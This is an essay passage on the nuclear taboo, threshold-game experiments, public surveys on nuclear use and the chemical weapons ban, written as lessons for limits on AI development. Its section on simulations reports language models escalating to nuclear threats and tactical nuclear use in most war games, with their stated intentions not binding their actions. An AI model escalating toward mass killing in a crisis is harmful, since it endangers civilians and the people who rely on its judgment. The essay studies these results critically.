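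More encouragingly, the tolerable range in the formula grows with the size of the loss. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the limit on *R* would be about 158, and even the group facing a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 would have reason to hold back. Governments that believed AI could destroy them might therefore restrain themselves without knowing where the danger began. But this depends on their believing it, and these experiments never tested a loss that large.

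Two governments could, however, agree on a training limit and know exactly where it lay without knowing whether disaster began above or below it. The Australian experiment comes closest to testing this situation. Each player proposed a group total, and the average of these proposals became the agreed target, which everyone could see. When uncertainty about the threshold was wide, players pledged less than the target required and then paid less than they had pledged. But the only penalty for falling short was that the others might pay less in later rounds.

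When the threshold lay between $108 and $132, the groups also tended to aim for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster. Another $2 from each player would have removed the risk, but only two groups in ten paid enough. Governments could make the same mistake if they set a ceiling in the middle of the experts' estimates because it seems the natural compromise.

Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* argues that a known threshold helps because "nature herself enforces" the agreement. Where nature can't enforce an agreement, Barrett and Dannenberg want the parties to impose a penalty themselves, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with trade restrictions. This seems to me the most useful idea for AI, and it can be expressed in terms of their game.

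Suppose each of two governments expects the other to retaliate if it crosses the agreed ceiling. The ceiling then corresponds to the threshold in the experiments, and retaliation corresponds to the loss. If the ceiling is clear, the governments are like the groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, all ten of which succeeded. If it is vague, each small step beyond it adds only a little to the chance of retaliation, as in the games where restraint collapsed. The comparison assumes that retaliation is as certain as the experimenters' deduction of €15, but retaliation between states is never that certain.

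This is an argument for clear limits in general, not for limits of kind in particular, because the threshold that worked in the laboratory was a number, 150. None of these experiments compares a ban with a cap, and none combines an unknown danger point with a penalty for crossing an agreed line.

### Language models in the same games

Researchers have begun to give these games to language models, which matters if governments or companies let AI agents act where they cannot consult each other. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to match a partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the popular answer often depended on culture. More reasoning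 did not help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote long justifications and then picked the first option on a list the experimenters had shuffled. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to the human level or above.

The main results come from open-weight models well behind the strongest now in use. Differences between developers may matter as well. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a focal-point game and one with payoffs of 10 and 7 that favour different players, and reports that cooperation varies across providers and model generations. An American and a Chinese system might therefore find different lines obvious, though neither paper tests that pairing in a dispute over arms.

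### Students and states

In some ways, the laboratory results seem too pessimistic about governments, which can negotiate for years, learn from precedent and take advice, unlike the students in the experiments. In an experiment by Sitzia and Zheng, which Isoni and colleagues review, teams of two chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were nearly equal. Repeated play also reduced the effect of an uncertain threshold.

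Other differences point the opposite way. A leader who accepts the worse half of a bargain has to defend it at home, unlike a student who gives up €1. Results from tripling a payment of a few dollars are also weak evidence about decisions that a government thinks will determine its survival. The threshold games gave every player the same money and options, and afterwards the experimenters told everyone exactly what each player had contributed, so no student could secretly buy fewer chips or claim that a missing chip did not count.

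## Historical evidence on the non-use of nuclear weapons

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, three days after Hiroshima. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Supporters of limits based on differences in kind rather than degree cite this record more than any other. Unlike the laboratory games, it involves real governments, including some that were losing wars. How strongly the record supports such limits depends on why the restraint has lasted, which scholars still dispute.

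### The rival explanations

Governments have refrained from using nuclear weapons even against enemies that had none. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) lists cases including the United States in Vietnam, Britain in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where it did not use them even to avoid defeat. Fear of nuclear retaliation, the usual explanation for non-use, does not fully explain this restraint.

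Leaders may have refrained from using nuclear weapons because the weapons had little military value. Generals may have had too few bombs, no targets that justified using one, or conventional weapons that were sufficient. If so, the records should contain many discussions of stockpiles and targets, and leaders should have become more willing to use nuclear weapons as the weapons improved.

The political scientist T. V. Paul attributes the record to a tradition of non-use. A leader who broke it would expect other governments to condemn him and to feel freer to use the weapons themselves. If Paul is right, we should find leaders talking about precedent and what others will think.

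Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo. She expects some leaders to call nuclear use wrong whatever its results, and others to complain that people who think so are limiting their options. Eventually, leaders should hardly ever discuss whether to use nuclear weapons. If the restraint is instead a convention that rests on shared expectations, as Schelling argued, leaders should refuse to use a tiny nuclear weapon as firmly as a huge one.

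To test whether the taboo explains non-use better than material interests do, Tannenwald read what American leaders said and considered in the war against Japan, where they used the bomb, and in three later wars where they could have used it with little fear of nuclear retaliation. She looked for "taboo talk", in which a leader either treats other people's revulsion as a reason not to use the bomb or says that using it is wrong in itself. She also asked who had to justify themselves, those who wanted to use the bomb or those who didn't.

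The taboo can hardly fail this test, because even silence can be read as evidence for it, since nobody needs to mention a rule that everyone accepts. But a leader with no military use for the bomb would also be silent. And when a leader treats the revulsion it would provoke as a reason not to use the bomb, that is largely what Paul would expect too.

Henry Stimson, the US war secretary in 1945, later wrote that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons". *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) reports that about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed soon after the war approved of the bombings.

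### Korea, 1950–53

Five years later, American officials were much less comfortable with using atomic bombs. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that even if the bombs achieved no more than conventional ones, the effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". When Truman let slip at a press conference that using them was under consideration, the British prime minister hurried to Washington. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

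The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had more practical objections. They wanted to keep a small stockpile for Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Other officers disagreed about the targets. In March 1951 a research group told the American commander that there were many large ones, but that almost no troops had trained to fight with nuclear weapons. In April Washington showed that it was willing to consider nuclear use by giving his successor, Matthew Ridgway, authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

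Tannenwald replies that the forces were unready partly because Truman disliked the weapons and had been slow to develop them. That may be true, but if a shortage of trained troops also counts as an effect of the taboo, it is hard to say what evidence would count against her argument.

Nina Tannenwald's best documents come from Eisenhower's first months in office. His National Security Council discussed using the bomb in Korea seven times in the spring of 1953. On 31 March he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles added that the United States could not use an atomic bomb in the present state of world opinion. Both men were speaking privately to their own advisers and had little reason to bluff, so their remarks show that they felt constrained by a taboo they did not hold themselves.

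It might not have stopped them. In May the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, including atomic weapons, in case the peace talks collapsed. China agreed to terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald accepts that China's decision partly explains why the United States did not use the bomb, and claims only that the taboo bought time by preventing its casual use.

Korea also makes it harder to separate her explanation from Paul's. Dulles was worried about America's reputation, but in 1953 nuclear weapons had gone unused for less than eight years, so there was not yet much of a tradition to break. He feared that allies and neutrals would be morally revolted. Leaders who didn't hold the taboo themselves still cared about reputation, because other people did hold it.

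### Vietnam

Vietnam is a harder test, because the United States lost the war without using its nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had very little to do with this restraint. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in November 1964 that he could not imagine a case for considering nuclear weapons. In September 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the war. The last, which he marked "virtually unthinkable", was to use small nuclear weapons to create a wasteland in part of North Vietnam.

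In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military, described some hypothetical weapons to planners at the State Department. One would use a nuclear explosion above the battlefield but have only conventional effects on the target. Another would use a nuclear explosion in the United States. The planners rejected them all. Cohen concluded that the type of nuclear explosive and its location were irrelevant, because the taboo was on setting off any nuclear explosive in anger.

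This is what Schelling's theory predicts, and concern for civilians doesn't easily explain it. But this evidence is one man's recollection from 1983, and he had a motive to blame prejudice for his failure to persuade anyone.

Other documents suggest that officials held back out of ordinary calculation. They feared that nuclear strikes on North Vietnam would bring China into the war. In February 1965 George Ball, an under-secretary of state, warned Johnson that using nuclear weapons against the Chinese would probably draw in the Soviet Union, and would expose America to the charge that it used them only on non-whites. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (1967), a study for the Pentagon by the physicist Freeman Dyson and three other scientists, found that the weapons offered no decisive advantage, and that American forces would be worse off if the other side responded with nuclear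 weapons. These findings cast some doubt on Tannenwald's view that there were plenty of suitable targets.

In 1969 Richard Nixon's aides planned Operation Duck Hook, a huge attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after mass protests that October. Tannenwald thinks that Nixon probably did not share the nuclear taboo, but that opposition from people who held it restrained him. The evidence for this is weaker than for Eisenhower, because the protesters were marching against the war and did not know about the secret nuclear option. Nixon did later write that nuclear use would have caused an uproar and damaged American foreign policy "on all fronts", but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, denied that the government had ever considered it.

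### The 1991 Gulf War

By 1991 senior American officials rarely discussed using nuclear weapons. Iraq had none, its troops were massed in a desert with few civilians nearby, and American and allied ships in the region carried nearly a thousand. Yet a Pentagon official said that nuclear weapons "were not part of our mindset". In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, although his officials kept making vague nuclear threats.

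The United States may have refrained from using nuclear weapons in the 1991 Gulf War because it could win without them. Tannenwald answers that it had good conventional alternatives partly because decades of stigma had pushed it to develop them. This is plausible but hard to test, since armies want accurate conventional weapons for many other reasons. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalls in his memoir *My American Journey* (1995) that he had his staff examine the nuclear options. They found that it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single armoured division spread across the desert. Powell showed the study to the defence secretary and then had it destroyed. The weapons' limited usefulness seems to explain part of the decision not to use them, but Powell would not have needed such secrecy if that were the only reason.

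### Taboo or tradition

Paul objects to calling the non-use of nuclear weapons a "taboo" and considers it only a tradition. A real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states train crews, choose targets and publish doctrines about when they would fire.

Tannenwald had answered earlier versions of this objection from the political scientist Scott Sagan and the philosopher Steven Lee. She admits that most taboos do not let people own the forbidden object and prepare to use it. But she argues that prohibitions develop gradually, and that this one has ruled out many uses that generals once planned, leaving little except use as a last resort. She adds that leaders called it a taboo and felt bound by it, which a rule of prudence would not explain.

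Both are partly right. Planning for war with the Soviet Union was routine, but according to Cohen, anyone in the Pentagon who seriously considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would soon have been in trouble. Some leaders in the record also show more moral concern than others. McNamara seems to have thought using nuclear weapons was wrong, while Eisenhower and Nixon mostly feared how others would react.

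The choice between "tradition" and "taboo" matters mainly for predicting what would happen after a breach. A taboo can survive a violation if everyone condemns the violator, whereas a tradition ends when someone breaks it. Tannenwald thinks use by terrorists or an isolated state might even deepen revulsion at nuclear weapons. But she concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than most, because there are few states, everyone would see the breach, and even a limited use might set a precedent. Her view on this point is close to Paul's.

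### Making and defending the firebreak

The tradition that Schelling relied on in his 1960 argument was very new. Tannenwald argues that in 1945 there were two precedents for how to regard the bomb. The air force saw it as another weapon for strategic bombing campaigns like those it had just fought. A group of atomic scientists suggested that it might become like poison gas, which public opinion would not let governments use. The War Department played down reports of radiation deaths from Japan, apparently because it feared the comparison with poison gas.

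Some early decisions put the bomb in a category of its own. In 1946 Truman gave custody of it to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with any future weapon of comparable effect.

By 1953 the United States had battlefield nuclear weapons small enough that they could have erased the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Eisenhower's government tried to have them treated as ordinary weapons. A policy paper that October said the forces should regard them as being as available as other munitions. In December 1954 NATO adopted a policy of using them first if the Soviet Union launched a conventional attack. Until about 1958 Dulles campaigned against what he considered a "false distinction", arguing that the newer weapons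 need not cause vast destruction.

Dulles failed to win over the public. Hydrogen bomb tests were scattering fallout around the world, scientists found radioactive strontium in milk, and a protest movement spread through North America, Western Europe and Japan. The Soviet Union encouraged the stigma against nuclear weapons because it had the larger conventional army and would lose less from a ban. In May 1957 Dulles told the National Security Council that world opinion was not yet ready for the use of nuclear weapons in local wars.

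This seems to be the best evidence that the line did not simply reflect the interests of the strongest state. The American government spent five years trying to get rid of it and failed, except in military planning. Large numbers of battlefield nuclear weapons stayed in Europe for decades.

Later governments defended the line by refusing exceptions, including some that looked harmless. The United States gave up "peaceful nuclear explosions" for industrial use in 1974. Cost and the environment were among the reasons, but Schelling thought the decisive reason was that such explosions would get the world used to nuclear blasts. In 1977–78 the neutron bomb, a small weapon that produced less blast and heat but more radiation, caused an outcry. Critics feared that it would make nuclear weapons seem usable, though it was hardly more inhumane than the warheads already in the arsenal. President Carter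 decided not to build it.

Nuclear weapons became a focal point through decades of argument, a point Tannenwald makes against the view that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was simply the obvious place to stop. Schelling's theory is compatible with this, because he thought a tradition could make a line obvious, but it explains much less about how people start such a tradition.

### Five mechanisms and one new weapon

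Dividing the explanations into self-interest and morality hides important differences within each, which become visible when the weapons change.

Fear of retaliation depends on how severe the retaliation would be and how credible the threat is. Nuclear retaliation would be so terrible that even a small chance of it deters. But a threat deters only if the enemy believes it, and he may doubt that any government would start a war that would destroy its own country. American strategists argued over this in the 1950s, when Eisenhower threatened massive retaliation and his critics replied that this left the United States a choice between surrender and suicide.

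Moral objections also come in two forms. Some people hold a *taboo* against the weapon itself, however small it is. Others object to killing civilians, on the principle of *non-combatant immunity*, and might have little objection to a nuclear strike on a warship far out at sea.

A fifth mechanism is *contestation*, the continuing argument over which moral rule applies. Leaders have duties not to use nuclear weapons, to defend their country and to spare civilians, and these can conflict. The duty that prevails is the one whose advocates win the argument and build a coalition around it, whether they act from conviction or for tactical reasons.

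Governments are now buying small, accurate nuclear weapons. The American B61-12 bomb can yield from 0.3 to 50 kilotons and may land within five metres of its target, while the warhead on a Minuteman III missile yields 300 kilotons. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a Minuteman strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people, and that accurate low-yield weapons might reduce this to as few as 700. The five mechanisms have different implications for such weapons.

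| What restrains leaders | Likely effect of small, accurate weapons |
|---|---|
| Cost of retaliation | Use becomes more likely, because a smaller strike may provoke a smaller reply |
| Credibility of threats | Use becomes less likely, because enemies believe a threat of limited retaliation |
| Taboo on the weapon | Little change |
| Non-combatant immunity | Use becomes more likely, because fewer civilians would die |
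| Contestation | Depends on which argument wins |

Credibility offers some hope, but weapons accurate enough to destroy an enemy's arsenal might tempt one side to strike first.

The most direct threat to a line based on a difference in kind is that people will dispute its justification. Campaigners often condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate, and advocates of accurate nuclear weapons can reply that theirs are not. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this argument in the 1980s, when American Catholic bishops condemned deterrence for relying on mass slaughter. If that argument prevailed, a line between accurate and inaccurate weapons might replace the one between nuclear and conventional weapons. Accuracy is a matter of degree, so the new line would raise the familiar problem of where to draw it.

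### The record up to 2026

Russia has put the most pressure on the line against nuclear use in recent years. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin has threatened to use nuclear weapons to protect "the existence of the Russian state, our sovereignty and independence". William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russian nuclear use in the autumn of 2022. In November 2022 the G20 governments, including those of Russia and China, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia widened the conditions under which its doctrine allows nuclear use in 2024, but as of October 2026 it has not used a nuclear weapon.

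Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, which is consistent with every explanation of non-use. Putin may have feared NATO's response or the loss of Chinese and Indian goodwill, or his generals may have seen little point in striking troops spread along a very long front. The documents that might show why are in Moscow, so outside researchers cannot study his reasoning from the records as Tannenwald studied Eisenhower's. But his threats do depend on the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. They frighten Western governments because even a small nuclear strike would seem different in kind from the missiles Russia already fires at Ukraine.

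Evidence from other nuclear states is mixed. Tannenwald cites the historian Avner Cohen, who found that moral reluctance as well as prudence restrained Israeli leaders in the wars of 1967 and 1973. India promised in 1999 never to use nuclear weapons first, but in 2003 it made an exception for chemical and biological attacks. Pakistan refused to join the promise. A treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether won the backing of 122 states in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

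### How much one unbroken record can prove

Tannenwald, in a later book also titled *The Nuclear Taboo*, accepts that it is hard to establish why something did not happen. During the decades without nuclear use, the major powers also fought no conventional war with each other, so a general aversion to war might explain both. She answers that only one side had nuclear weapons in many smaller wars, and that deterrence explains non-use worst in these cases.

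Eighty-one years without nuclear use is a short record for judging how safe the line is. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through all 81 years without it would have been about 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 8 per cent. The record therefore makes a high constant risk unlikely, but it is quite compatible with a lower risk that few people would accept.

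In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. Many soldiers and officials shared his belief that any effective weapon eventually becomes normal. The continued non-use of nuclear weapons is a single case, but it is enough to refute that general rule. It does not establish that the limit lasted because it was based on a difference in kind rather than degree, since there was no parallel limit on, say, the size of nuclear explosions to compare it with.

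### Building a new line

A taboo would be very hard to create on purpose. The nuclear taboo began with the destruction of two cities and prevailed in Washington only after another fifteen years or so of fallout, protest and diplomacy. Luck also helped. Tannenwald suggests the taboo might never have formed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, and she thinks the slow spread of the weapons gave it time to develop.

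A convention requires less, since two governments could agree on a category, write down what belongs in it and keep to it for selfish reasons. Parts of the nuclear line came about this way, including the UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction and the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests. But the test ban followed years of public pressure, and governments might not have agreed to it otherwise. An AI agreement without similar public pressure would depend more on each side's ability to detect and punish violations.

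Most AI proposals would also require more restraint than nuclear non-use does. Governments seldom have reason to use nuclear weapons, and the line against using them still lets governments keep them. A limit on AI development would stop governments from building systems they might expect to profit from every day. If companies were already doing what the limit forbade, there would also be no record of restraint to build on. The nuclear case is encouraging here, because the line formed after the United States had used nuclear weapons twice with the approval of most Americans.

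Negotiators of AI limits could also learn from how people defended the line against using nuclear weapons. Rejecting peaceful nuclear explosions and the neutron bomb kept that line simple, though it meant giving up some things that might have been useful. The reasons negotiators give for a ban also matter. If they banned a kind of AI system because it was unreliable, the ban would lose its justification once someone built a reliable one.

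## Surveys and simulations of the nuclear threshold

Survey researchers can describe the same imaginary crisis to many people, vary one detail, such as the military advantage of using nuclear weapons, and compare the answers. Support for nuclear use should rise with that advantage if people regard it as an option with drawbacks, but should barely change if they regard it as unthinkable.

### Imaginary strikes on al-Qaeda and Iran

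In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) surveyed Americans about a hypothetical nuclear attack on al-Qaeda and found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. Support rose sharply when a nuclear strike was more likely than a conventional one to destroy the target. People who opposed nuclear use seemed to do so mainly because other states might follow the precedent and attack the United States or its allies. This concern is closer to T. V. Paul's tradition of non-use than to a taboo. It is also a self-interested reason to observe the limit, which a self-enforcing limit needs.

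*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) modeled its survey on the choice Truman faced in 1945. Respondents read a mock news article in which the United States caught Iran violating a nuclear agreement and imposed severe sanctions, and Iran responded by attacking an American aircraft carrier. The attack killed 2,403 people, a number that The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* traces to Pearl Harbor. The United States could then invade, which might kill 20,000 American soldiers, or use nuclear weapons against Iranian civilians.

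The researchers varied how many civilians would die. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that 60 per cent supported the nuclear attack when it would kill 100,000 people, and almost 60 per cent when it would kill two million. The smaller attack would kill five civilians for every American soldier it might save, and the larger one would kill a hundred. If concern for civilians were a strong restraint, approval should have fallen sharply. Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve, according to Stanford News (2017).

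Earlier polls found that fewer Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima than in 1945, which suggested that Americans were turning against nuclear use. Sagan and Valentino think those polls are misleading. Japan has become a close ally and the anger of the war has faded, so the answers may reflect changed attitudes toward Japan more than attitudes toward nuclear weapons.

### Publics in other countries

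Janina Dill later joined Sagan and Valentino to study public opinion in Britain, France and Israel as well as the United States. In all four countries, people preferred conventional weapons, all else being equal, but supported nuclear ones when those would work better. Support also fell as the expected number of civilian deaths rose, whereas in the Iran survey it had hardly fallen. Perhaps the number of deaths matters to people when they decide whether to accept a nuclear strike, but matters much less once they have accepted one that kills 100,000.

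A government that uses nuclear weapons also has to worry about opinion abroad. NSC 68, an American policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would probably support a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that more people in Western Europe would doubt it was just. Schwartz (2024) tested whether foreigners are harder to persuade by giving Americans and Indians scenarios such as a war with Iran or a terrorist group's underground atomic laboratory, and varying which country used the weapon. He reported in Lawfare that people supported a nuclear strike by an ally or partner as much as one by their own government. Between 37 and 54 per cent favoured the strike even when a foreign country carried it out.

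These results weaken one basis for the tradition of non-use, the fear of condemnation abroad. John Foster Dulles thought in 1953 that allied opinion made the bomb unusable, and his successors may have less to fear from that opinion. But in most of these comparisons, roughly half the public or more still did not support the strike, which would be hard for an allied government to ignore. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider nuclear retaliation.

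### What approval means

Researchers disagree about how much these percentages show. Some think the taboo is weak, at least among the public. Others think the details of the scenario swayed respondents. In the Iran survey, the enemy had already killed thousands of Americans, and the alternative to the bomb was a bloody invasion. An equally effective diplomatic solution was offered only in an additional version of the survey. Few real crises give a president such a strong case for using nuclear weapons.

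Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the earlier researchers relied on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment that used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, so people were judging a real candidate in a bitter contest. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment with questions about international law and different framings of the choice, and concluded that norms against targeting civilians do significantly restrain American opinion. Other researchers have found that support falls when people hear about the disadvantages of nuclear use.

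Scholars also disagree about what a taboo is. For Harald Müller, a taboo allows no exceptions, so a public that approves of nuclear use in any circumstances doesn't hold one. Carpenter and Montgomery think a taboo can be conditional. Most people think killing is wrong but accept it in self-defence, and they might treat nuclear weapons similarly if their country's survival were at stake. The surveys are fairly strong evidence against a taboo as Müller defines it, because people with an absolute objection should have refused even with a strong justification. They are weaker evidence against a conditional taboo, although the Iran scenario put soldiers' lives at risk and not the survival of the United States.

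*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that altered the Iran scenario and looked at political identity, gender and people's inclination to punish. It concludes that people have no general attitude to using nuclear weapons in war, because so much depends on the context and the person. If so, the 60 per cent figure applies to one scenario and does not measure the strength of the taboo.

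All of these surveys are also limited because they present people with the nuclear option and ask for an opinion. In Tannenwald's account, the taboo often worked earlier, by discouraging officials from raising the option at all, and a survey cannot measure that restraint. She told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint on nuclear weapons now is that people think of them as different from conventional ones. The surveys partly support her claim, since people preferred conventional weapons when both would work equally well, but many were willing to choose nuclear weapons for a military advantage.

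### Officials in war games

Officials, not the public, decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so their attitudes matter more. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of American war games from the Cold War, in which members of the national security elite played out crises. The players worried about retaliation and about a reputation as warmongers. Because they knew that nobody would die, they might have been readier to use nuclear weapons than in a real crisis, so their caution is good evidence that these worries were strong. But their colleagues were watching, and using nuclear weapons too readily in a game might have damaged an official's career.

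Like the Americans who feared setting a precedent, Pauly's players seem to have been thinking about how others would respond. People could reason this way without regarding nuclear weapons as unthinkable.

### Language models as leaders

More recently, researchers have used language models as players. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that Rivera and colleagues found several models prone to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by the scenario's wording.

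In Payne's own study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw a description of each option but not the score Payne used to rank it. Each leader also announced what it intended to do but was free to do something else.

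At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side reached or passed the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. That figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne ranked a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, and a game with only the threat still counts. He notes three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

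| Model | Reached the level of tactical use | Reached the level of threatening cities | Reached full nuclear war | Highest level it chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% | Threat to strike major cities |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | Attack on the capital and cities |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | Final warning before such an attack |

The game included random accidents that replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action it had chosen. Gemini chose full nuclear war once.

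According to Payne, all three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as different in kind from conventional fighting, but still crossed that line in most games. They nearly always stopped short of destroying cities. Their firebreak was therefore based on the effects of an attack rather than the weapons used, and it was much higher than the one governments have kept since 1945. This result fits the earlier argument that a conspicuous line doesn't restrain players who expect to gain by crossing it.

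### How the rules rewarded escalation

Under the simulation's rules, escalation was likely to bring a gain. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and nuclear weapons had an added advantage against conventional forces. A large enough lead won the game outright. A threat to destroy cities had its full value only if a state had already used nuclear weapons, which gave states that wanted the most from their threats an incentive to cross the nuclear threshold first.

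If both sides used tactical nuclear weapons, each lost about 23 per cent of its conventional forces that turn, but nothing in the rules represented the condemnation that Eisenhower and Dulles feared. In one scenario, allies would defect from a leader who backed down, but no scenario mentioned allies who would desert a leader for using nuclear weapons.

Some of the instructions also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, the models read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read about the nuclear taboo, but also that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which is less surprising given that both the scoring and the scenarios put weakness at a disadvantage.

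Deadlines seem to have made a large difference, particularly to GPT-5.2. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In the deadline games, the player holding more territory when time ran out won, so a player that was behind on the last turn had little to lose by escalating. These games also had different scenarios, and Payne cautions that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

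The rules don't explain everything, though, because models playing under the same rules clearly differed in how readily they escalated. In the scenario about watching allies, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini reached the level of threatening cities in the same scenario. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence.

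Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also suggests that the human taboo may be more fragile than it looks, because no leader has yet faced enough pressure to break it. His games don't provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations. Researchers would need to have people play under the same rules, and to run versions in which a state that used nuclear weapons lost its allies. Without those comparisons, the games are weak evidence that models have no nuclear taboo, and better evidence that a model's restraint in one setting may not extend to another.

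### How far the line depends on public conviction

The surveys would be alarming if public revulsion were the main thing preventing nuclear use. A president with as strong a case as in the Iran scenario could expect majority support at home and considerable support among allied publics. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* concluded that anyone counting on the public to restrain President Trump could take no comfort from Sagan and Valentino's results.

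But the line has lasted while the public held these views, at least since researchers began measuring them this way. Governments' fear of retaliation, of losing allies and of setting a precedent probably explains much of why it has lasted. These fears depend on what a government expects other governments to do, so they could also support a limit on AI that the public has not thought much about.

Public conviction probably matters most before a decision, when someone has to argue for crossing the nuclear threshold. People in a survey receive the justification with the number of lives saved included. A real president would have to make the case against opponents who disputed that number, and support tends to fall when people hear the other side. If a limit on AI had no committed defenders, a government could justify breaking it by claiming that a more capable system would save lives, and few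 people might dispute the claim.

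## The chemical weapons ban from the Iran–Iraq war to Syria

The history of chemical weapons shows what can happen when governments cross a line drawn by kind rather than degree. Governments have broken the ban several times, sometimes openly, sometimes in secret, and sometimes with chemicals that are legal for other purposes.

### The first bans on gas

At the Hague Conference of 1899, governments renounced shells that spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet developed one. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, report that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres released chlorine from cylinders. The ban covered only projectiles, so Germany could say it had complied with its wording. Germans also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Britain retaliated with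 chlorine that September, and both sides later used deadlier gases.

After the First World War, diplomats had to choose between "no gas" and "some gas". At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. That treaty never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol banned only use, so governments could keep making gas. Many joined while reserving the right to reply in kind, so in practice they were promising not to use gas first.

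Italy broke the promise by using gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used gas in China. Some people therefore expected gas to be routine in the next European war.

### Restraint in the Second World War

Nazi Germany murdered people with poison gas in its extermination camps, but neither it nor the Western Allies used gas on the battlefield. Most historians attribute this restraint partly to threats of retaliation, public and official revulsion, and the armies' lack of preparation. They disagree about which mattered most.

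The political scientist Jeffrey Legro emphasises the role of the armies. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000), he points out that Germany had not put many of its newest agents into usable weapons when the war began, won its early victories without gas, and was short of raw materials. Fear of Allied retaliation also influenced its armed forces. His earlier book, *Cooperation under Fire*, traced the lack of preparation to military culture. Officers who had planned around other ways of fighting saw gas as a distraction.

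Richard Price, who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, thinks this explanation is incomplete. He and Tannenwald point out that fear of retaliation did not stop governments from using firebombs or attacking merchant ships with submarines, and ask why they should have feared retaliation with gas more. They answer that decades of condemnation had already set gas apart. Legal and moral opposition also kept armies from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon, which explains much of the unreadiness that Legro describes.

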